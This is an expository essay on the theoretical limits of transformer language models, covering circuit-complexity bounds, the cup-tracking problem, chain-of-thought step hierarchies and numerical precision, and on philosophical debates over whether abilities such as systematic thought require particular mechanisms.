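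In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal found a limit that does apply to soft attention. They assume that, for an input with n positions, the numbers inside the network have a precision proportional to log n bits, enough to number the positions (20 bits can number a million). A threshold circuit of fixed depth can then do the arithmetic of one layer, including the averages that attention takes. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another of fixed depth, so every problem the transformer can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far more precision than anyone could use in practice. With a constant number of bits per number, as on real hardware, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

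Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the limits are hard to remove, because parallelism makes training on huge amounts of text affordable.

These upper bounds are proved, but many of the conclusions people draw from them are still unproved. To show that one pass can't solve a particular problem, one also has to show that the problem lies outside TC⁰, and complexity theory has very few proofs of that kind. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length). Most theorists would be astonished if the two classes were equal, but Merrill and Sabharwal are still assuming that they differ when they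 say that a single pass cannot check whether a given grammar generates a given string. The n³ argument above and Hahn's result on hard attention need no such assumption.

### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and somebody swaps two of them at a time, 1,000 times. The task is to read the list of swaps and give the final order. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping those in places 2 and 5 gives BECDA. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order would give EACDB.

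With only two cups, the order of the swaps would not matter, and a network could answer by checking whether the number of swaps is odd. Three or four cups require more elaborate counting, but threshold circuits of fixed depth can still do it. Nobody has found a family of such circuits for five cups.

The best-known shortcut is to merge neighbouring swaps. Any series of swaps amounts to one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cups, and a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the combined effect of any two rearrangements. Each round of merging in pairs roughly halves the number of rearrangements left, so reducing 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement takes ten rounds, and reducing a million takes twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few to complete them.

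The class NC¹ consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. A fixed-depth threshold circuit that tracks the cups would therefore yield one for every problem in NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) argues that following chess moves and working out what a piece of code does can contain the same problem. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) finds it in videos of objects changing places.

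If the precision is constant, the conjecture isn't needed. We can turn a string of bits into swaps by writing "swap places 1 and 2" for each 1 and "swap places 3 and 4" for each 0. Cup A then ends up in place 2 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. A network that could track the cups at every length could therefore solve parity, but AC⁰ does not contain parity.

A transformer may still be able to track exactly 1,000 swaps in one pass. If each round of merging took two layers, twenty layers would be enough. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a proof that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the length suffices for any task of this type without written steps. Hahn also notes that for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that is right on every shorter input. So if a deep model fails at 1,000 swaps, it is more likely because training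 did not find the merging procedure than because of the theorem.

The task becomes easy at any length if the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap. There are 120 orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 lines covers every update. A list of 1,000 swaps then takes 1,000 easy updates and about 5,000 written letters. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers has no mechanism for repeating a step as often as the input requires, and training cannot add one. An essentialist needs this sort of case, although the remedy here is to let the same network write before it answers.

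Experiments on small transformers are consistent with this account. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* reports that writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on combining rearrangements, most of all in networks with few layers. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), the experimenters trained four-layer transformers on lists of 8 to 128 items, including the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The models that learned to write the running result solved every length. When the experimenters erased the written steps at test time, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the rate expected from guessing among the 60 possible answers.

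The same collapse happened on addition modulo 60 (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60), which a network of fixed depth can do in theory. So a collapse after the steps are erased shows that these particular models had come to rely on them, but it isn't enough to show that the architecture can't do a task without them.

### How much each written step adds

What a transformer can compute when it writes intermediate steps before answering depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. The table gives the main results for numerical precision proportional to the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the number of steps. It draws on Merrill and Sabharwal and on the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

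| Written steps | Example for 1,000 symbols | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| logarithmic | about 10 | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| linear | about 1,000 | everything that a finite automaton can, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| polynomial | 1,000,000 for n² steps | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | no maximum | every computable problem |

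A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once from left to right, can track the cups with 120 states. The positive results for linear and polynomial steps assume that attention averages equally over the best-scoring positions and that the transformer's normalisation step, which rescales the numbers between layers, is slightly generalised.

Ten written symbols add so little because a circuit can try all the possibilities. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, the model could have written only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. A circuit can check them all in parallel, keep the one in which every symbol is what the transformer would have written, and read off the answer. With 1,000 written symbols there are about 10³⁰¹ possibilities, too many for a circuit to check. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for logarithmic steps is looser than the survey's, but they likewise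 know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that raising any reasonable step limit of at least n to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve new problems. For instance, if n is the input length, some problem can be solved in n¹·⁰¹ steps but not in any fixed multiple of n steps. The proof uses the fact that transformers with written steps and Turing machines can simulate each other with a moderate slowdown. The theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns then implies that a limit of r⁹ steps lets transformers solve more problems than a limit of r. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding inputs with filler symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length.

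This result does not rest on any conjecture. A model whose written reasoning never exceeds, say, a hundred times the length of the question is therefore not Turing complete, even with perfect weights and unlimited precision for marking positions. For problems that need a polynomial number of steps, Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer that many times would be impractical.

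### How many symbols fit in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network needs no written steps, but it does need two binary digits of precision for each symbol on its stack. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits along with a sign and an exponent, so it can hold about 12 symbols.

Suppose the top symbol is a 1, so the number lies between 3/4 and 1, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart. The twelfth symbol from the top contributes either 2⁻²⁴ or 3 × 2⁻²⁴, and the format can store both. A thirteenth would contribute 2⁻²⁶ or 3 × 2⁻²⁶, which is less than that spacing. The computer rounds the smaller value down to zero and the larger one up to 2⁻²⁴, which corrupts the twelfth symbol as well. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 significant binary digits, raises the capacity to 26 symbols. A stack of a million symbols would need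 two million binary digits in a single number.

Keeping the memory in written text requires far less precision, because the network needs it only to tell positions apart, and 24 binary digits can distinguish more than 16 million of them. Any fixed precision still fails once the text is long enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a network with a constant number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs, because each position's share shrinks until the network can no longer represent it.

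### What finitude shows

Critics of the completeness argument often object that no deployed model meets the conditions of the theorems. A deployed model has a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and position markers for a limited number of places. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) contains a proof of Turing completeness but acknowledges that its unbounded window is a limitation.

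On the strict definition, the critics are right. If a model always picks the most likely next token based only on the last N tokens, it must stop or start repeating itself by the time it has been through every possible window of N tokens. The number of possible windows is finite, about 10 to the power of 1.28 million for a model with 100,000 different tokens and a window of 256,000.

The usual reply is that laptops and people are finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 38 billion possible states, so it would also repeat itself eventually, but nobody concludes that it can't run general programs. This is a fair answer to the claim that being finite alone disqualifies neural networks, but it doesn't show that a language model is finite in the same way as a laptop.

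If a laptop runs out of disk space during a long calculation, its owner can attach a bigger disk and run the same program on the same processor. A person who knows long multiplication needs more paper for bigger numbers, but no further lessons. With a table of sums, however, somebody has to build a bigger table to handle longer numbers. It makes sense to call the laptop and the person general despite their limits, because they already have the whole procedure and need only more storage space.

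Computer processors, like transformers, have a fixed set of position markers. A processor with 64-bit addresses can label only about 18 billion gigabytes of storage. It can get past this limit by moving through its storage one place at a time, as a Turing machine does.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, apply much the same distinction to transformers. They separate a fixed system, in which one trained model handles inputs of every length, from a family of ever larger models with longer context windows or higher numerical precision. They argue that many proofs of Turing completeness are about such families. These proofs show how large a context window or how much precision a computation needs, but they do not show that any single deployed model is Turing complete.

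Li and Wang's constant-size transformer falls between the two. It can solve exactly those problems whose memory requirement is proportional to the length of its window. The window can be lengthened without retraining by changing the relative positional encoding (which marks how far apart two tokens are) according to an explicit formula. The transformer would still be a family under Cui and colleagues' criterion, because the window grows, but in practice lengthening the window seems closer to attaching a disk.

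A trained model may be harder to extend. BERT, an early transformer language model, learned a separate vector for each position, so it has none for positions beyond the last one it learned and needs further training to handle them. On its own, a model with a fixed window and position vectors of this kind must therefore be rebuilt or retrained for longer tasks. A model with external memory can be like the laptop, but that depends on how the surrounding software selects what goes into the window. Cui and colleagues compare several methods of selection.

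- The software may replace old text with a short summary whenever the window is full. The system then has a constant amount of working memory, however long it runs. It could still track the cups, because a summary needs to hold only the current order, but it could not match brackets nested to any depth.
- The software may slide the window along a stored text, deleting a token at the front and adding the model's output at the end. This gives the system memory proportional to the length of the input.
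- The software may let the model call a tool that runs Python programs. The system is then Turing complete whatever the model is like.

The last case shows that we can learn little about a model from Turing completeness. The tool supplies the general machine, so even a model that never wrote a working program would be part of a Turing-complete system. The model has to contribute the right program, or the right next step, for the task.

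A general procedure may take too many steps to be practical. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* describes an imaginary world in which companies spend billions on sorting lists by insertion, which puts each item in its place one at a time. Sceptics keep naming a length of list that the method will never manage, and they keep being wrong because it works for lists of any size. A much stronger objection would have been that insertion takes on the order of N² steps to sort N items, while better methods take about N log N. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against about 20 million.

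## The argument that an ability needs a particular mechanism

The limits on depth, precision and written steps depend on how hard a problem is to compute, not on what it is about. Essentialists usually focus on a particular ability, such as understanding a sentence or planning in an unfamiliar situation. They argue that the ability needs a certain kind of mechanism, M, and that neural networks lack M. The best-known version of this argument predates ChatGPT by more than thirty years.

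### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), set out to refute connectionism, the proposal that thinking is the activity of a network of simple connected units. They begin by observing that nobody understands the sentence "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. By contrast, somebody using a phrase book could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

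Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same holds for thought, including the thought of animals. They would bet that any animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. The same holds for inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to the shop from a statement that two people or four people, including John, went there can also infer it from a statement about three.

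Their explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. On this view, which they call Classical, the thought that John loves the girl consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, and the thought that the girl loves John consists of the same symbols in a different arrangement. Mental processes respond to the arrangement. A Classical machine might follow the rule "whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, write P". This rule turns "A&B" into "A", and it also works when P is a long expression, because it depends only on the form of the whole expression.

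Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this machine with a network that has one unit for "A&B" and another for "A", with a connection that lets the first excite the second. The network makes the same inference, but the label "A&B" is only for the reader. The unit has no parts, so the connection doesn't help the network infer "C" from "C&D", which requires separate units and a separate connection. Such a network could easily simplify statements with three or five parts and fail on those with two or four. A connectionist could reply that brains happen to contain all the matching units. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that the connectionist must then name a mechanism that ensures the match, and that the only known candidate is a Classical architecture.

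This argument shows that an unsystematic network would be just as natural as a systematic one, so connectionism leaves a pervasive fact about minds unexplained. It doesn't rule out a systematic network.

Symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could build sentences from a subject, "loves" and an object, but list "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object. It would generate "John loves the girl" from reusable parts, but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this by assuming that any noun phrase can fill either position. In a footnote, they cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one structure as subjects and another as objects. This is an empirical finding about children, and a symbolic theory could have accommodated the opposite result.

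Symbols do let a system work with fewer parts. With 1,000 noun phrases and 100 verbs, one can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million sentences like "John loves the girl". A grammar covers them all with 1,100 entries and one rule, while a network with a separate unit for each sentence needs 100 million units. The strongest reason to think this ability needs reusable parts is therefore that a system without them would be far too big, but those parts may or may not be symbols.

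### Later versions of the argument

Pinker defended a related position in a 2022 debate about language models on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He argued that a strategy that is clever for one goal can be stupid for another, as when a basketball player wants to lose, and that no physical system has perfect knowledge of how its environment works. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that people would develop "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose algorithm.

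He regarded GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, as a gadget for extending text. He argued that human language serves mainly to express and recognise intentions, and that GPT-3 had no way to do either. He also thought that enormous training sets could at best compensate for its lack of a world model. As evidence that people use a different mechanism, he noted that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years.

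The comparison with children is good evidence that people learn differently from networks, but it provides little evidence about what a network can eventually do. Pinker separates the question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from whether bigger networks are the way to better AI. He adds that a machine can match or exceed a natural system by other means, as aeroplanes do.

Pinker's point about intentions is easier to check, because he used it to explain why nobody relied on GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs. People now use language models for all three. The later models were also trained to follow instructions, so their success doesn't show that scale alone was enough. But either the mechanism he thought was missing appeared in the same general kind of network, or those tasks did not need it.

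Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thinks general intelligence is a distinct property that a system either has or lacks, whereas Pinker thinks there is no such thing. In an online exchange, Ruthenis argued that a universally capable system needs both a Turing-complete way of building models of any environment, including abstract ones, and a planning algorithm that can use whatever models the system builds. He calls the planning algorithm general intelligence. In his account, an animal that tries a new fruit learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether it is good, through built-in rewards. A person who has forgotten noughts and crosses and hears the rules again can work out that the centre square is a good move before playing a game. A system without the planning algorithm could store the rules but would need practice to use them.

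Ruthenis holds that this ability is all-or-nothing because Turing completeness is all-or-nothing. His opponent in the exchange objected that computers became Turing complete decades ago and that programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways, without the leap one would expect from Ruthenis's account. The opponent thought that humans surpassed other animals because language let them gradually accumulate better concepts and methods.

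Another problem with the inheritance claim is that no planner can make good use of every model that a Turing-complete system can build. Imagine an environment with a button that starts some computer program and a lamp that lights up if the program ever halts. A planner that could always tell whether pressing the button would eventually light the lamp would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Real planners succeed with some models in some amount of time, so their ability is a matter of degree.

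Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, give a different argument for the premise that networks lack M. They argue that nobody needs to hunt for hidden mechanisms in artificial networks, because people designed and built them and so already know the mechanism, what the networks are for and what function they should approximate. They regard talk of "black boxes" as mystification that helps to sell AI. They accept that nobody can fully predict what a network will do, but point out that this is equally true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand perfectly well. They also maintain that networks, as statistical models, can provide only correlations. If so, networks cannot have any ability that needs more than correlation.

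In a blog post replying to them, kripken (2026) agrees that people know a network's purpose and the arithmetic of its units. They don't know the level in between, which the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. It comprises a system's representations and the steps it performs on them. Training gives a network examples of right answers but doesn't specify how to reach them. If you're playing against a chess program, it hardly helps to know that its goal is to win, or to have its computer in front of you. It helps much more to know that it calculates only three moves ahead, because you can then prepare a threat that takes four.

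Guest and colleagues ask why somebody who understands one unit would not also understand thousands of them. Part of the answer is that several units together can compute functions that no single unit can. Suppose a unit receives two bits a and b and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has weights v and w, and it outputs 1 if va + wb is at least t and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both bits are 0, so t is greater than 0. It must output 1 when either bit alone is 1, so v and w are each at least t. But then v + w is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both bits are 1. Three units can compute this function. The first outputs 1 if a + b is at least 1, the second outputs 1 if a + b is at least 2, and the third outputs 1 if the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

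Guest and colleagues are right that engineers know the architecture and the training procedure, but the essentialist's premise is usually about a trained model. If we replaced the weights of Bates's compiled parenthesis checker with random numbers, its design would stay the same, but it would no longer check parentheses. We therefore can't tell from the design alone which of the two networks we have. This doesn't show that trained models contain sophisticated algorithms, and kripken says nobody has proved whether training leads to any algorithms beyond statistical ones.

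### One ability, several mechanisms

An older objection to the premise that the ability needs M is that the ability may be multiply realisable, which means that different mechanisms can produce it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines Martians who behave just like humans. Psychologists from both planets discover that the two species have very different mechanisms. For example, one species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates each sentence into a logical notation, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds the work of translation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

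In 1972, Block and Fodor distinguished types from tokens, the individual instances of a type. Each instance of adding two numbers may be a physical event in a brain or a machine, even if the instances share no physical description. The claim that every ability has a mechanism is therefore much weaker than the claim that every ability has one particular mechanism.

Addition, for example, does not need a loop. The two-unit network described earlier uses one to pass the carry along, but a transformer can also add correctly by looking up all the carries at once.

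An essentialist can respond by making M more abstract. Every method of addition must let the rightmost column affect the leftmost, because a carry can travel the whole way. Tracking five cups through a list of swaps probably takes more successive steps as the list gets longer. The objection doesn't apply to these claims, because they describe what any mechanism for the task must do. But the more abstract M becomes, the more kinds of network can satisfy it, and the harder it is to tell from a network's diagram whether that network satisfies it.

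Fodor and Pylyshyn's M is fairly abstract in this sense. Symbols can consist of neurons or transistors, but they require that the parts of a symbol structure correspond to physical parts of the system, and that these parts and their arrangement cause the system's behaviour.

### Networks that implement the mechanism

A defender of completeness can reply to the premise that networks lack M by building M out of network units. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is possible, and they quote the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland on how to make an arbitrary computing machine out of threshold units. They answer that such a network merely implements a Classical mind and offers no rival account of how the mind works. They compare it with the VAX, a computer of the time. Electrical activity went on in parallel throughout almost the whole machine, yet most of its programs ran one step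 at a time, and a description of the circuits would not have shown what the program did.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain the systematicity of thought, it isn't an adequate theory of cognitive architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (a system of structured mental symbols), it isn't an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

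Either outcome is bad for a psychologist who hopes that networks will replace symbols. But the second outcome does not limit what a network can do, because a network that implements a mechanism has that mechanism. The mere-implementation reply supports a theory of the human mind, and it relies on the premise that networks can do whatever symbol systems do.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that networks by their nature cannot have expandable memory. A Turing machine can receive more tape without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes its connections. The argument fails if the memory lies outside the connections. Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores a growing stack in the digits of its activation values, and a language model can store intermediate results in text, both without any change to the weights.

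It isn't always clear whether a network implements symbols. One design, associated with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, represents a sentence by combining a pattern for each person with a pattern for that person's role. Let (2, 1) stand for John and (1, 3) for the girl. Adding the two patterns gives (3, 4) for both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so the sentences would be indistinguishable. Now let (0.6, 0.8) stand for the role of lover and (−0.8, 0.6) for the role of loved one. The design multiplies each number in a person's pattern by each number in the pattern for their role, which gives a two-by-two grid for each person, and then adds the two grids.

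| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 0.4, 2.2 | −1.8, 2.6 |
| The girl loves John | −1, 2 | 1, 3 |

Multiplying the first number in each row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, shows who does the loving. In the first sentence, the top row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2 and the bottom row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the answer is (2, 1), which represents John. The same calculation for the second sentence gives (1, 3), which represents the girl. The method works for any person in either role, so a network that represents one of these sentences in this way can represent the other.

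The network is systematic by design, but no part of the square stands for John alone, since every number depends on both people. A strict Classicist will say that the network has no symbols with parts, while a more relaxed one will say that it implements them in an unusual way. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions this design among several attempts to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and observes that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. The disagreement is partly about the words "part" and "implementation", and it doesn't affect whether the network can do the task.

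### Block's lookup table

Block invented his best-known machine to refute a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type within an hour in which at least one side talks sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process.

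Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but we can't judge the go-between's ability from them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection works only if something the machine says, or would say, reveals that lack. Such evidence looks difficult to find, because the programmers can include any reply they like and prepare for a test of any fixed length.

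If Block is right, two systems can compute the same function while only one of them thinks. A proof that some network represents the function does not show which mechanism a given network uses, because a network that stored the whole list would also satisfy the theorem.

The lookup table is also a problem for essentialists. It gives sensible replies without symbols, a world model or a planning algorithm, so that ability doesn't need M. If the ability in question is thinking, it may well need M, but a system could then lack M without ever giving a wrong answer. In that case, the essentialist argument gives no reason to expect a network to fail at any task.

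An essentialist can reply that the table is too large to build. Inputs of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A trained model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs of three tokens, so the model could not store even a separate "yes" or "no" for each one.

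A model that responds sensibly to a wide range of long, unfamiliar questions must therefore exploit regularities in language or in the world. This supports a modest version of the premise, that any system small enough to build needs something more compact than a lookup table. That could be one general procedure or a large set of narrower ones.

Block doesn't supply a more specific M either. He claims only that some kinds of processing rule intelligence out, so his Martians can still be intelligent. He says his machine's processing lacks "richness" and that he wishes he could explain what richness is. He needs only one clear counterexample to refute a definition of intelligence, but an essentialist who wants to predict what language models will never do needs a much fuller account of what is missing.

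### When "it lacks M" is a testable claim

Suppose a model outputs 505 for 367 + 238 instead of 605. Saying that the model lacks real understanding of addition only redescribes the mistake. The same explanation would fit any other wrong answer, and it doesn't help predict which sums the model will get right.

Suppose someone proposes that the model uses the shortcut described earlier, in which a column receives a carry only if the two digits in the column to its right sum to 10 or more. This explains why the answer was 505. The 7 and 8 send a carry to the tens column, but the 6 and 3 sum to only 9, so the shortcut sends none to the hundreds. The proposal also predicts that the model will get 367 + 258 right, because 6 and 5 sum to more than 10. If the model gets that sum wrong, that is evidence against the proposal. In this form, the claim that the model lacks a way to pass a carry through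 several columns is testable, because it describes the mechanism without mentioning the failure and predicts where failures will occur.

Tampering with two systems can reveal differences between them even when their outputs are identical. Deleting one conversation from Block's list affects only exchanges that would have used that conversation. Lowering the carry unit's threshold from 10 to 9 in the two-unit adder causes an error whenever a column totals exactly 9, in numbers of any length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this sort of test into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, by requiring its explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

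Researchers have tested systematicity in a similar way. *Systematicity* presents psychological data in which people generalise purely on the basis of structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. In simulations, two widely used types of network did not generalise to the same degree. Tensor networks, which support relational processing, overcame this limitation. Here the claim that a network lacks a mechanism had a definite meaning, and supplying the mechanism made a difference. The result counts against the first two designs, but it also shows that a kind of neural network can provide the missing mechanism.

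Similar tests can be applied to language models. In kripken's example, a model correctly summarises a scene in which a soldier urges a man called Crevyzik to run. The name surely appears nowhere in the model's training data. If the model treats names as variables, as in algebra, any other invented name should work as well. A paper that kripken cites found that language models were fairly robust to changes of name in mathematical problems, but significantly less robust to changes of number. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call that a gap, since the structure of the problem is the same. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so the result doesn't show that a mechanism is missing.

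Showing that a mechanism is absent is usually harder than showing that it is present. A theorem can prove absence for every setting of the weights, as with the problems that no single pass through a transformer can solve. For a particular trained model, researchers have to examine the model's internals, and their methods are still limited. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), they can dissect only toy models or small fragments of larger ones, individual units often encode several unrelated concepts, and an explanation may reflect the researcher's story more than the model's computations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that the field also lacks a general logic for drawing conclusions about mechanisms from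 experimental results. A failure to find M is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks it.

Ruthenis's threshold is especially hard to test. He grants that a weak general intelligence would be very difficult to distinguish from an advanced collection of learned skills. If so, behaviour alone would not show whether a system had just crossed the threshold, and a tester would need to know what his planning algorithm looks like inside the system. He has described what the algorithm does, but suggested in the exchange that discussing the specifics in public might be unwise.

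## Whether a collection of tools can be complete

A collection of tools can itself be a complete medium, one in which anything could be built. Essentialists sometimes assume otherwise when they contrast such a medium with a trained network, which they picture as a random collection of tools left by training. For logic gates, we can work out exactly which collections are complete.

### What logic gates can build

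The NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone are enough to build every Boolean function (every function from a fixed number of bits to one bit), provided the builder can use as many as necessary and feed one gate's output into others.

NAND gates alone can compute every Boolean function. A NAND gate that receives the same bit twice outputs the opposite bit, so it works as NOT. A NAND gate followed by NOT is AND, and a NAND gate with NOT on each input is OR. Every Boolean function has a finite table of inputs and outputs. For each row with output 1, AND and NOT gates can detect exactly that input, and OR gates can combine the detectors' outputs.

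A much smaller circuit is often enough. XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, takes four NAND gates: p = NAND(a, b), q = NAND(a, p), r = NAND(b, p), and the output is NAND(q, r).

| a | b | p | q | r | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the four gates computes XOR, but the circuit as a whole does, so someone who searched the gates one by one for an XOR mechanism would not find it.

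No combination of AND and OR gates gives NOT. Changing an input of either gate from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. Any circuit of these gates has the same property, because a change from 0 to 1 can only cause later gates to change from 0 to 1, but NOT lacks it. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits, and circuits of AND and OR gates can compute only 166 of them. This is an ideal case for an essentialist, because the collection provably lacks something that more of the same gates cannot supply. But adding NOT gates makes it possible to compute all 65,536 functions.

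The tools must also combine. If NAND gates can't feed into one another, a thousand of them still compute only NAND. Limiting how many gates can be chained in a row also restricts what a circuit can compute. The XOR circuit has three gates on its longest path, and no circuit of two-input NAND gates with at most two on its longest path computes XOR. A transformer's fixed number of layers is a restriction of this kind.

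A collection of tools can be complete even if it is chosen at random. In 1941 the logician Emil Post published an exact test for completeness. He identified five properties that, like the one AND and OR share, belong to a whole circuit whenever they belong to every gate in it. A collection is complete if, for each property, at least one of its gates lacks it. By this test, 56 of the 256 possible gates with three inputs are each complete on their own, and ten picked at random from the 256 have about a 99.8% chance of forming a complete collection. Whether a collection is complete depends on which tools it contains and how they can combine.

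A threshold unit with a weight of −1 on each of two inputs and a threshold of −1 is a NAND gate, so even the simplest networks have a complete set of parts. Essentialists who speak of tools must mean larger parts, such as a circuit that passes on a carry or matches a bracket. Once training ends, the weights fix the connections between these circuits, and those connections stay the same for every task.

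A machine with fixed wiring can still combine its operations in any order. A computer processor is a fixed circuit with a limited set of instructions, and programs combine those instructions in any order by storing results in memory. Even one instruction can be enough, such as one that subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given place in the program if the result is zero or less. A language model that writes intermediate steps can likewise use one of its circuits, write down the result, and use another circuit on that result. Researchers have to test a particular model to find out whether it can do this in whatever order a task requires.

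### Modules in the brain

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about the brain. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised the view that the mind consists largely of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems. Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* quotes a description of the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", for tasks such as recognising faces, foraging and watching for predators. On this view, general learning happens only inside particular modules, if it happens at all.

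Cannell defends nearly the opposite view. He thinks the brain starts with a system for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learns all its other significant algorithms. He cites an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. This area developed features typical of the visual cortex and supported vision, though not as well as the normal area does. He also mentions blind people who find their way by echoes, and whose brains process the echoes mainly in areas that usually serve sight. But he grants that the same areas appear in the same places in nearly everybody, which seems to favour built-in modules.

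The ferret experiment shows that a patch of brain can take on a different job when it receives different signals. But both jobs involve analysing sensory signals, so the experiment is weak evidence that the brain could learn any computable function. People's failures to learn certain things would not refute Cannell either, because people may just lack the time or memory, as a laptop can.

Cannell calls a universal learning machine more powerful than a Turing machine because it programs itself. Its advantage is that nobody has to supply the program. It can't compute anything a Turing machine can't, since a Turing machine could run the same learning procedure.

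Cannell expects learning to produce specialised modules too, so the two sides disagree mostly about where modules come from. Their origin doesn't determine what they can do together. People multiply long numbers on paper by combining sight, memory, language and control of the hand, though presumably none of these evolved for multiplication. Inherited modules could be very general if they combine freely, and a universal learner could end up with narrow abilities if its experience is narrow.

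### Heuristics and general procedures

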